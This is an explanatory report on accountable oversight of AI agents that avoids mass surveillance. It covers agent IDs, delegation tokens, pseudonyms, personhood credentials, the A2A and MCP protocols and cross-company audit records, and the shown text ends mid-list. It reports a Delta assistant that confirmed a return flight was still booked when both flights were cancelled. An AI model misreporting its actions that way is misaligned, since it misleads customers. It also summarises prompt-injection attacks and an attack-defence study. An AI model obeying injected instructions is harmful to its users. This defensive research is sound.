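# Oversight of AI agents without mass surveillance: identity, communication protocols, logs and access to records

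## Why watching AI agents can mean watching people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling tools or sending messages, with little supervision. For example, a system that finds a hotel, fills in the form and pays for the room is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a hotel barely qualifies. People use agents to shop, book travel, write and negotiate, and companies use them for sales, support and staff administration. Overseeing agents means being able to find out what an agent did, stop it where necessary, and determine who is responsible for any harm. This is harder than with ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps and often works through other companies' agents. It is also more sensitive because most of what an agent does is its user's private business.

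### Who sees what

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to set out what outsiders would need to know about agents in use. The user is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users. It may not have developed the underlying model. Microsoft, for instance, put OpenAI's models into its own products. A service provider operates a tool, website or interface that the agent uses, such as an airline's booking site or a bank's payment system.

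The deployer runs the agent, so by default it sees every input and output, including the user's instructions, the pages the agent reads, the messages it sends and the purchases it makes. A service provider sees only the requests it receives and the answers it returns. Chan and colleagues add that a deployer can choose not to store what it sees, out of respect for users' privacy.

Users can know less about their own agents than the deployer does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided a detailed trace of the agent's actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. Nearly all 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a deployer without its own model commonly passes its users' text on to a model supplier too.

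### A flight nobody asked for

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small case. (The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and has no official standing yet.) A user asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. They want a refund, but it is unclear whom to ask for it.

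The user's own agent may have passed on the dates but dropped the word "cheap". The agency's agent may have received a clear request and picked a more expensive fare anyway. Or the airline's agent may have had no economy seats left and sold the nearest alternative. The user sees the same ticket in every case. The sequence from the user through the agents to the final action is called a delegation chain, and each company in it sees only its own part. The deployer of the user's agent can see the original instruction and the first message. The agency can see that message and its own request to the airline. The airline can see only that last request, which may look like an ordinary order for a business-class seat. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a normal feature of tasks that cross several companies, where there may well be no single party that holds the complete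 trace.

Something like this has already happened inside a single company. In August 2026, a Delta passenger asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) reports that the assistant confirmed the return was still booked, but her refund receipt listed both flights as cancelled. The blog guesses that the assistant submitted a cancellation of the whole ticket, or that Delta's ticketing system took the request for one. The passenger could tell from the contradictory documents that something had gone wrong, but not where.

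Airlines have reacted in opposite ways. United has barred outside agents from booking for travellers, citing exposed account credentials and "unintended purchases", as CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Mastercard, the travel-technology firm Travelport and two partners have completed a live booking by an agent with a major international airline. According to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, the customer approved a specific flight and amount, and the system checked the payment against that approval before any money moved. This check would probably have prevented the unwanted business-class ticket, provided the user read the fare before approving it, but it would not have shown which agent made the mistake. It also requires a person to approve the payment, which is part of what people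 wanted to hand over.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measure for making agents more visible, and each comes in mild and severe versions.

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions that shows that an AI agent is acting, or which one. The least detailed kind is a line in a web request that marks the sender as an AI agent. The most detailed is a unique number that leads to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, a file that can list the underlying model, the agent's permissions and goals, and the user behind it. In their example of a financial scam, a regulator who receives complaints matches the identifier on the transactions to the card, then asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Practice at the end of 2025 was far from this. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of disclosing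 that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Seven agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and six imitated ordinary browser traffic.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with software, and flagging or blocking the bad ones. It does not require keeping a record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes an abusive message without saving the conversation, and they note that some cloud companies already sold business customers a service with live checks for abuse but no logging. Google's "no logging" version kept logs for 72 hours. But a monitor can only catch what it can recognise on the spot. A business-class ticket is a normal purchase, so a monitor at the airline would have had no grounds for flagging it.

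Activity logs are stored records of selected inputs, outputs and actions of an agent. They suit the flight case best, since the dispute starts after the event. They can hold brief summaries or every word. Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is retired, because some harms surface late.

Investigators generally learn more from more detailed records, which also expose more about the user, but the two do not increase in proportion. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary for general readers of the paper of the same name, Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the inputs and outputs. That would not settle the flight dispute, because a record that one agent contacted another at two in the afternoon does not show who asked for business class. But an investigator could settle it with a few facts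 from each message (the cabin, the price limit, the cancellation terms), without the conversation in which the user explained why they were travelling.

### An agent's records are its user's records

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over a wide range of people's activities, information about the agents "might be tantamount to information about the users". They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because a person's errands are scattered across many shops, offices and websites, while an agent's errands all run through one deployer. Similarly, a January 2026 report on agents by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants among the new risks.

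To protect privacy, an overseer could record only metadata, such as which sites an agent contacted and when, and leave out the contents. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested how much such metadata reveals in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. They studied research agents, which answer questions by searching and reading across the web, in cases where users run them on their own machines for privacy. The attacker was a passive observer on the network, such as an internet provider, who could see which domains the agent visited, in what order and when, but not page contents or prompts.

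The agents were easy to spot because each question set off a short burst of visits to between 70 and 140 domains, unlike a person browsing by hand. The researchers generated example prompts, recorded the traffic each one produced, and used the pairs to build a model that inferred prompts from traffic. By their own measure of similarity, the model recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. An observer who could follow the same user over several sessions could infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as gender, religion and political ideology, with high accuracy. The attacks still worked with 40% of the traffic hidden, and the defences the researchers tried reduced the attacks' effectiveness by 29% on average.

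Part of the data came from synthetic personas, and the attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that domain names are sent unencrypted. The study shows what such data contain, but not what internet providers do with them. Still, the results make "we only keep metadata" a weak reassurance. A deployer's log of sites and times would hold much the same information, usually with the user's account attached.

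Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge this problem in their own proposal. They call audit records of agent activity "intrinsically rich in information about the User". They also note that investigators need a shared identifier to connect records from different companies, and that others can use the same identifier to follow a user from one service to the next.

### Accountability, auditing, monitoring and mass surveillance

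Arguments about agent oversight often confuse related terms, some of which Nian and colleagues distinguish. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system complied with the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence. Auditability is a system's ability to produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to work. Monitoring means watching actions as they happen, and it may leave no evidence for an audit.

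Responsibility in this sense must lie with a person or a company. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* states that agents are not legal entities and that nobody should treat them as such, even if organisations may be tempted to blame them for errors. An audit therefore has to trace an agent's actions to a deployer, a service provider or a user, which involves handling information about identifiable people. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how the evidence is designed, but admit that they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed audit records with data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only what is needed for a stated purpose.

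*Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (Emmerson, 2014), a report to the United Nations by its special rapporteur on the subject, distinguishes targeted surveillance from mass surveillance. According to Emmerson, targeted surveillance starts from prior suspicion of a particular person or organisation, and almost every state requires somebody to authorise it. A judge or official can therefore weigh the intrusion against what it is likely to yield. Mass surveillance gives the authorities bulk access without prior suspicion of anyone, so nobody weighs the intrusion for each individual. Emmerson was writing about states and intercepted communications, whereas agent records are mostly held by companies that need some of the data to run their service. This difference matters less than it seems, because his account includes laws that oblige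 private companies to keep data so that the authorities can search them later.

Here, mass surveillance means collecting, or being able to search, records of people's activities in general, without a specific reason to look at each person. The same log can be used for an audit or for mass surveillance, depending on how much it holds and whether anyone needs a reason before looking at it.

### Five questions for any design

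Most of the disagreement over a particular scheme comes down to its answers to these questions:

1. What does the system record by default, before anyone has a complaint?
2. Who holds the records: the user, the deployer, the service provider, an independent body or the state?
3. Can anyone join one person's records together? (The technical term is linkability, the ability to tell that two records concern the same user or agent.)
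4. Who may open the records, and on what grounds?
5. Does each opening itself leave a record, so that someone can later check whether the grounds were real?

The third question is easy to underrate. Jeong and colleagues could infer traits because their observer could link several sessions to one user, so no single session had to contain anything remarkable.

Suppose a central store received every message that every agent sent or got back. Its single operator could then link all of each person's activity. To resolve the flight dispute, an investigator would only have to read the messages in order and see where the word "cheap" was lost. But the store would also hold everyone else's journeys, symptoms and debts. Good rules could give respectable answers to the fourth and fifth questions, but the rules can change while the data remain. A store that lets its operator search people in general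 already meets the definition of mass surveillance, even before anybody misuses it. It also provides weak evidence, because every finding depends on one operator's honesty. Kühlewind and Birkholz have each party record its own behaviour partly to limit the trust placed in any single point.

At the other extreme, nobody keeps any record of what agents do. All five questions are then easy to answer, but the user has no evidence to support a refund claim for the ticket. The ICO's principle that organisations remain responsible is little help when each of three organisations can blame the other two. Privacy also improves less than it might seem, because the deployer still sees every message, the airline still needs the passenger's name and payment, and the internet provider can still see the pattern of visits from which Jeong and colleagues reconstructed prompts.

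## Identifying an agent and the person it acts for

Suppose a small hotel receives forty bookings overnight, all from AI agents, and no guest turns up. The hotel wants to know who made the bookings, but "who" can mean several things, and proposals for identifying agents often don't distinguish between them.

| Claim | What it is enough for | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an agent" | Telling people that they are dealing with software; separate limits for agents | Almost nothing |
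| "This is that agent" | Blocking it after a complaint; asking its deployer to stop it; connecting several incidents | Nothing by itself, but a lasting label gathers a history |
| "A real person answers for it" | A fixed number of accounts or bookings for each person | That the user exists |
| "This is the person" | Suing; the checks that banks must make on customers | Legal identity |

To prevent a repeat, the hotel could limit each person to two open bookings. It would need proof that each agent acts for a person, but it wouldn't need the person's name unless it wanted to sue for the lost income.

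A system can identify one party behind an action and miss another that matters more. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins, gives two examples. When an agent works through its user's account, the service often logs the action as the user's, so the log doesn't show that an agent was involved. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to tools, had the opposite problem. It let any software register itself with a tool and receive an identifier. The tool could then recognise that software next time, but had no record of the developer, company or person behind it.

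### Labels for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an agent's identifier to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with a system. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Blocking the whole model would cut off everyone else who uses it. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. An agent's identifier could similarly lead to documentation of the system, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created.

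In one scenario described by Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers. The phone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of the call, but never learns the user's name. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do the same by tracing network addresses, though more slowly, and that a scammer could avoid the scheme by running the agents without a deployer. The identifier is more useful when an agent moves between services. A website can cancel a misbehaving agent's access key, but that doesn't protect the next website the agent visits. If several sites report the same identifier, the deployer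 has a reason to shut the agent down.

All this assumes that the identifier is genuine. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, forge one in a deployer's name, or copy a real one onto a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. The deployer signs the identifier with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Copying is harder to prevent because the copied identifier still carries a valid signature, so the deployer has to tie the identifier to each message the agent sends. Copying is also the most unpleasant of these attacks because it casts suspicion on an innocent user. For this reason, Chan and colleagues advise investigators against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

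### Someone who answers for the agent

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held responsible. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, divide it into two steps, establishing who somebody is and connecting that identity to the agent. Neither step has to be public. Similarly, any witness can write down a car's number plate, but the registry is needed to identify the owner.

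*AICID* (2026) describes an early prototype of a register that publicly links AI systems doing scientific work to their human operators. Each record also lists the model and version and the resulting papers. A public link suits research, where authors sign their work anyway, but it would be very badly suited to an agent that books medical appointments.

The responsible party also does not have to be the user. Chan and colleagues mention the manager who reviews an agent's work, the company that employs the user, and an insurer that shares the risk. For a company's own agents, the company's name is usually enough, and a customer does not need to know which employee typed the instruction. Sometimes no technical scheme is needed. When Air Canada denied liability for what its website's chatbot had told a customer, nobody had to prove whose chatbot it was, and the judge held the airline responsible.

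Binding matters more when the sender is a stranger or can pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with AI and streaming it from numerous fake accounts. Spotify needed to know that one man controlled all the accounts, and being able to tell the accounts apart did not show this.

Other assurances concern the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, how closely a person supervises it, or whether it deletes sensitive data after a task. Certification means that someone vouches for such a claim, ideally after checking it, but it can be unreliable. TRUSTe (later TrustArc), for example, said that it verified websites' privacy policies before awarding its privacy seal, but often did not check them at all. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than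 websites without it. This is plausible because a seal that is easy to get is most useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and making their procedures public. A digital signature on the certificate would not have helped, because it proves who issued the certificate but not whether the issuer checked the claim.

### Giving an agent limited permission

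Binding shows whom to hold responsible for an agent, but not what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to establish both. It extends two existing standards, OAuth 2.0, which can let a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without their airline password, and OpenID Connect, which is used for "sign in with Google" buttons. In OpenID Connect, an OpenID provider, such as Google, confirms to other sites who the user is.

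The proposal uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

- The user's ID token comes from the OpenID provider and describes the user, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It can hold a bare identifier or add documentation of the agent's abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token carries the user's own signature. It contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, the permitted actions, an expiry time, and an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn permission.

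Applied to the cheap flight, the procedure would run like this:

1. The user logs in with the provider and registers the agent there. The deployer could do the registration in the background.
2. The user signs a delegation token that allows this agent to buy one economy ticket for at most $300 before midnight.
3. The agent presents the tokens to the booking service.
4. The service checks the signatures, matches the fingerprints, confirms that the permission is still in force, and compares the order with the limits. A business-class ticket for $900 fails this last comparison.

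But the user said "cheap", not "economy, at most $300", and no booking system can enforce "cheap". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into exact rules for the user to approve. The translation can still be wrong, but the user has a chance to catch the error before the agent spends any money. South and colleagues acknowledge that users will miss some errors, and that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

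#### Narrowing the permission at each hop

The booking agency's agent now needs permission as well. If the user's agent passed on its own token, the agency could use every permission in it, so each agent should pass on less than it received. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires services to check the whole delegation chain and forbids agents from granting more than they hold.

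Cryptography can enforce the rule even if an agent in the middle is dishonest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a recent system that uses Macaroons, a type of token to which anyone can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a text into a string that nobody without the key can predict. The issuer starts from a root key *K* and computes:

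- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token number)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "economy only")

It hands over *s*₁ and the list of restrictions, but not *s*₀. The user's agent can add a price limit by computing *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most $300"), and it passes only *s*₂ and the longer list to the agency. The agency can add restrictions in the same way, but it cannot delete "at most $300" because that would require *s*₁, which it cannot compute from *s*₂. Anyone who holds *K* can recompute the chain from the list and check that the final string matches.

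In this simple form, an airline without *K* has to ask the issuer to do the checking. Another weakness, according to the survey, is that a model may choose the original restrictions. The mathematics prevents later agents from widening a permission, but it does not show whether the original limit was sensible.

South and colleagues also describe a looser method for agents that communicate in ordinary language. For example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its permissions. The accounting agent replies with its exact interpretation of those permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This leaves a useful record, but the method relies on the accounting agent to keep to what it wrote. South and colleagues call the reliability of this third party a critical point of failure.

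*AI Identity* (2026) found in April that OAuth handled a single hop in a delegation chain well, but that no protocol could prove which person had authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop. Narrowing and two-way signing of delegation tokens were not yet used in production. The airline in the flight dispute is at the third hop, counting the user's instruction to their own agent as the first. The paper concludes that systems of many agents will stay "fundamentally unaccountable" until this changes. That seems too strong, since the agency and the airline are known companies with records that a court can demand. But investigators have to reconstruct from those records what a token could have shown directly, perhaps using identifiers sent with each request.

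#### Taking the permission back

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire, so short lifetimes are attractive. The user can end it sooner by withdrawing it at the address given in the token, but this works only if services check that address before they act.

Withdrawing permission is harder when one agent serves many people. If one customer withdraws permission from the booking agency's agent, that agent must lose its authority to act for them but keep its authority to act for everyone else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a design that cuts a single link in the network of delegations and preserves a shared agent's access as long as another independent path of authorisation remains. If an attacker has taken over the agent itself, South recommends that the organisation delete the agent's identity and notify every connected system. These measures do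 not recover money the agent has already spent.

#### What a valid token leaves open

A valid delegation token shows that somebody with the user's key allowed this agent to take a certain kind of action, but not that the user wanted this particular action, that the agent understood the request, or that the service delivered what it confirmed. If the user had allowed "flights up to $1,500", the business-class ticket would have passed every check. An agent that is following a prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in a web page or message) presents the same valid tokens as before.

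Tighter permissions reduce the gap. The survey mentions one system that ties signed credentials to a specific call, and another that tracks budgets and past actions to reject forbidden combinations. The second could stop an agent from buying ten $300 tickets when the user meant to buy one. Approval of the exact purchase, as in the Mastercard and Travelport booking, is tighter still. A token that describes the action more exactly proves more, but it requires interrupting the user more often.

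### A different name for each service

These schemes make it easier to trace an agent's actions, but also to track its user. South and colleagues warn that OpenID providers handle every login, so a provider could track an agent's dealings with a clinic, a bank and a political organisation. The services could do the same without the provider if the agent gave them all the same identifier.

A partial remedy is to give each service a different pseudonym:

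pseudonym = HMAC(secret key, service name)

Suppose each user has one secret key. From one user's key, the function might return a string beginning with 7c1f for the airline and one beginning with e90a for the clinic. The airline gets the same string every time, so it can recognise a returning customer's agent, count complaints against it or block it. If the airline and the clinic compare their lists, they find no matching strings, and without the key they cannot tell whether 7c1f and e90a belong to the same user.

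The secret key is essential because without it, the deployer would be scrambling the user's email address and the service name with a public function, and anyone could run a list of known addresses through the same function and look for matches.

Anyone who has a user's key can link that user's pseudonyms across services. If a deployer stores the keys of a million users and the airline reports the pseudonym 7c1f, the deployer can compute the airline pseudonym for each key until one matches, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. It can then compute that user's pseudonym at the clinic and everywhere else. An investigator could use this method to trace a complaint to an account. A thief with a stolen key file or a government with a court order could do the same, and the method works on old records as well as new ones. If the keys stay on users' own devices, the deployer loses this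 ability, though it may still see the agent's messages.

Pseudonyms also do not hide other identifying data. An airline and a hotel that both hold a passenger's name and card number can link their records without a shared identifier. The method works best for services that do not need a name, such as search, price comparison or a discussion forum. Even there, one service can build up a long history under one pseudonym. Adding the month to the service name would limit that history by creating a new pseudonym each month, but it would also let a blocked user return when the month changed.

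If users hold their own keys, a service that receives 7c1f cannot check where it came from. A user whom the airline has blocked can generate a new key and return unrecognized, and the hotel's forty bookings could come from one person with forty keys. Somebody has to limit the number of keys per person, preferably without learning what each person does with theirs.

### An intermediary or an anonymous credential

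One solution is a trusted intermediary that checks each user's identity once, keeps the result to itself, and tells services only that a responsible person exists. Anyone harmed can ask the intermediary to reveal the user's name or to use it on their behalf, for example to forward a legal claim. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues compare the intermediary to an internet provider, which can disclose information about a customer in response to a criminal investigation. They leave open who should be allowed to make these requests and on what grounds.

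The hotel could find out whom to sue this way. But the intermediary holds the names of all users in advance, although hardly any of them will ever be investigated, and a break-in or an overreaching government could expose them all at once. Splitting the information reduces this risk somewhat. If the deployer knows only which account belongs to a pseudonym, and the intermediary knows only which person belongs to an account, neither can identify a user without the other.

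*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes the opposite approach, where nobody can do the tracing. A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. The user's device then stores the credential. When a service asks for it, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof that the user holds a valid credential and, where necessary, has not already used it to register with that service. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The user has a different pseudonym at each service, and the system is designed so that nobody can link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records.

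This solves the problem of the forty keys, because a person with one credential gets one pseudonym at the hotel, however many agents they send. Adler and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one buyer at an auction sends several agents with very low offers to make the seller doubt what the item is worth. The site's operator could tell that all the offers come from the same person without knowing who it is. The operator could also suspend that person, who would then be unable to vouch for any new agent there.

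But the hotel could not sue the person behind the agent, because legal claims require an identifiable defendant, which Adler and colleagues acknowledge a personhood credential alone does not provide. Stolen credentials are also harder to cancel, because the issuer must be able to tell which one was stolen, and the design deliberately leaves it with as little information as possible. Short expiry dates reduce the need for such information but make people renew more often. People can also lend or sell their credentials, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service sets no limit on how often someone can use one. They prefer several competing issuers, so that no single one gains too much power. A determined person could then hold several credentials, so the scheme limits mass deception but does not guarantee one account per person.

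The two approaches suit different risks. When the likely harm is spam, fake reviews or repeated free trials, suspension is usually enough and there is no good reason to collect names. An intermediary, often a bank that already knows the customer, is better when an agent can run up a debt or sign a contract, because the other party needs someone to pursue.

### What exists, and how well it works

Companies can already buy identity systems for their own agents. South's white paper names products from Microsoft and Okta and says they hardly work with one another. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey from March 2026, also reports that without common standards, platforms issue credentials and handle delegation and revocation in incompatible ways that are hard to audit.

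Agents on the open web usually identify themselves by a name in the request, which any impostor can copy. A signed web request is more reliable. The deployer publishes a public key, which websites use to check the agent's signature on each request. The signature also covers the destination and the time, so an impostor who copies it cannot use it at another site or much later. It shows that the request comes from a particular deployer's agent and need not reveal anything about the user. Most agents in the AI Agent Index, however, lacked even a published stable identifier and network addresses for websites to check.

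Few studies have measured how much identification improves security. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) provides some measurements for agents that work across organisations. In its design, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which issues signed certificates to its agents. An agent's identifier is a fingerprint of its public key, and the certificate links this identifier to the organisation and a role. Partner organisations exchange their authorities' public keys, so they need no common authority. A receiving organisation checks that the sender holds the right private key, that a partner issued the certificate for one of its own agents, and that nobody has revoked it. The certificate identifies the organisation that answers for the agent but has no field for a user.

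The researchers simulated a federation of eight universities or similar organisations and tried 14 kinds of attack on two of them, using five language models. They added the defences one at a time and recorded the share of attacks that failed:

| Defences in place | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Check of the agent's key | 49% |
| Check of its certificate as well | 61% |
| Check that the approved model, tools and instructions are running | 76% |
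| Rules for individual actions | 84% |

The identity checks thus produced 18 of the 41 points of improvement. They were very effective against the attacks they were meant for. Attacks by an outsider with no credentials failed 20% of the time without defences, and always failed with the key check. But when someone secretly replaced an agent's model, the key and certificate stayed the same, so the identity checks never detected the change. Prompt injection succeeded about half the time, both at the beginning and at the end. One organisation's agent could also tell another's to change its records, and this usually worked until the researchers added rules for individual actions.

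Together, the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible next to the seconds that a single call to a language model usually takes. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

The totals may not be fully reliable, because some of the values behind them are inferred from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks that the researchers ran in every configuration, the improvement was from 40% to 80%. The models were small and old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones might refuse more of the attacks on their own. The simulation also ran as one program with a single monitor that saw every hop, so Nguyen and Husain left out delegation tokens, but the companies in the flight dispute have no such monitor.

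ATI's privacy protection is also incomplete. According to the ATI paper, certificates and logs can reveal which organisations deal with each other, and the design lacks full controls to prevent this. If people used the design for personal agents, an identifier derived from one lasting key would create a further problem, because every service would see the same identifier. A separate key for each service would avoid this, as separate pseudonyms do.

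### Anonymity and targeting

Critics can object that any such system will end anonymity online and make users easier to attack. The researchers who propose identifiers take this objection seriously. *IDs for AI Systems* compares identifiers to the cookies advertisers use to follow people across websites, and warns that companies and political campaigns could use an agent's history to influence its user. It also says that services might rank users and unfairly turn some away. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, attackers could search leaked logs for valuable targets, find out which websites a target's agent often visits, and plant malicious instructions there. The paper also warns that a loss of anonymity, or even the fear of it, could deter whistleblowers.

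Most of these dangers come from one lasting identifier that everybody can see. If an agent uses a separate pseudonym for each service, a leak from one site does not reveal which other sites the agent uses, and an advertiser cannot build a profile across sites by matching identifiers. The larger remaining danger is the deployer's table of users and pseudonyms. A deployer already knows its users' accounts and can see what their agents do, but anyone who obtains both the table and a service's records can search those records by person. Only keys on users' devices or anonymous credentials prevent this, and they also remove the hotel's way of finding out whom to sue.

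The objection is also right that a voluntary scheme may not stay voluntary. Adler and colleagues argue that if trustworthy users can easily show that they are trustworthy, others will suspect anyone who does not. They count this as an advantage because it exposes bad actors, but it would equally cast suspicion on a dissident or someone who merely distrusts the issuer. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore recommends that services still admit agents without an identifier, at a slower rate if necessary, and require identification mainly where an agent can do serious damage, such as moving large sums of money.

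Refusing all identification would not necessarily preserve anonymity either. Adler and colleagues expect websites overrun by fake users to demand identity documents, and they cite a Chinese government proposal for a national system tying online activity to legal identities. This prediction supports the pseudonymous alternative they advocate, but it is plausible. A hotel that cannot tell forty customers from one prankster will probably ask for a passport scan if it has no better option, and it will then hold far more information about its guests than a pseudonym would have given it.

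## What agents tell each other, and how a chain of requests is traced

A delegation token can show an airline what a traveller permitted, but the dispute over the cheap flight depends on what the agents told each other. Many agents now communicate in a shared format, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open technical projects. By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Support can mean little more than an endorsement, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built the protocol into their cloud platforms.

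### A protocol for agents and a protocol for tools

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a few kinds of object that agents exchange. In the flight case, the user's agent and the booking agency's agent would use them like this:

1. The user's agent fetches the agency's Agent Card, a file at a standard web address. The card lists what the agency's agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in.
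2. The user's agent sends a message, such as "one adult to Lisbon on 12 May, lowest fare".
3. The agency's agent answers directly or opens a task, which has its own ID and a status such as "working", "completed" or "failed". If it needs the traveller's date of birth, it sets the status to "input required" and waits.
4. When the booking is done, it attaches the ticket to the task as an artifact, the protocol's word for a result.

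An A2A card describes the agent that offers a service. It does not name the user behind an agent, although the more detailed agent cards proposed by Chan and colleagues could. Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable version, came out in March 2026 and added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Signing is optional, and as with certificates, a signature does not show that the claims on the card are true.

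A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the other agent gets a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through. This lets competitors' agents cooperate and keeps the agency's information about other customers inside the agency. But the airline cannot see why the agency's agent asked for a particular seat, and an auditor has to work from the messages unless the agency opens its logs.

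The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The agency's agent might use MCP to search a fare database and A2A to order the ticket from the airline's agent. The user's agent sees the A2A messages it exchanges but none of the agency's tool calls. If the agency's agent searched the database with the wrong filter, an investigator would need the record of that tool call, which only the agency (and perhaps the database's operator) could have kept.

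### What the protocols require

Technical standards use "must" for a binding rule, "should" for a recommendation that needs a good reason to ignore, and "may" for a free choice. Most of what an investigator would want from A2A is a "should":

| Matter | Status in A2A |
|---|---|
| Encrypting connections in live use | Must |
| Checking that a caller may see a task before showing it | Must |
| Keeping personal data out of logs, unless it is required and protected | Must |
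| Logging failed logins, refusals and suspicious requests | Should |
| Providing an audit trail for sensitive operations | Should |
| Passing on a trace identifier with each request | Should |
| Storing the messages of a task | The agent decides |

The last row is the most damaging for the flight dispute. The agent that runs a task chooses which messages to keep in the task's history, and it may leave out anything that came before the task began. Under the specification, clients are not supposed to rely on the history unless they have agreed on it separately. The agency's agent can therefore drop the request for the lowest fare without breaking any rule, so the user's agent has to keep its own copy.

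The protocol's own identifiers do not connect the whole chain either. Each agent generates IDs for the tasks it runs, so the agency's number for the booking is unrelated to the airline's. A2A also has a context ID, which groups the tasks of one conversation, but the agency does not have to use the same one with the airline. Messages do not carry the user's identity, so the receiving agent has to establish it from the login. They do carry a role, either "user" or "agent", but "user" means the side that makes the request, so in the airline's copy of the order the "user" would be the agency's software.

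*Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, A2A's guidance for companies, recommends the web standard W3C Trace Context to fill the gap. The first system generates an identifier, and every later system copies it into its own requests and logs. Engineers use this to find out which of many servers slowed down or failed. Tracing works across companies only if all of them take part. The software provider aion has published an A2A extension for passing trace identifiers along, which helps where the agents on both sides support it. A trace identifier shows that two requests belong together, but not who authorised them.

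MCP also leaves most of this open. The 2025 versions of its specification recommended that the software calling a tool keep a log for auditing, but did not specify what the log should contain or how long to keep it. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Sarker (2026) points out that neither protocol defines a delegation chain that outsiders can verify cryptographically.

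### Separate records with a shared thread

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to add the missing layer. Their draft of September 2026 assigns each party the record of its own part. The user's side records what the user asked for and approved, the agents record their decisions and the authority they pass on, and the services record what they carried out. There are four types of record:

- An interaction record holds a conversation, either between the user and an agent or between two agents.
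- An action record describes something an agent did, at the point where it took effect.
- A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- An authorisation transition record shows a change of permission, such as an approval, a withdrawal or an expiry.

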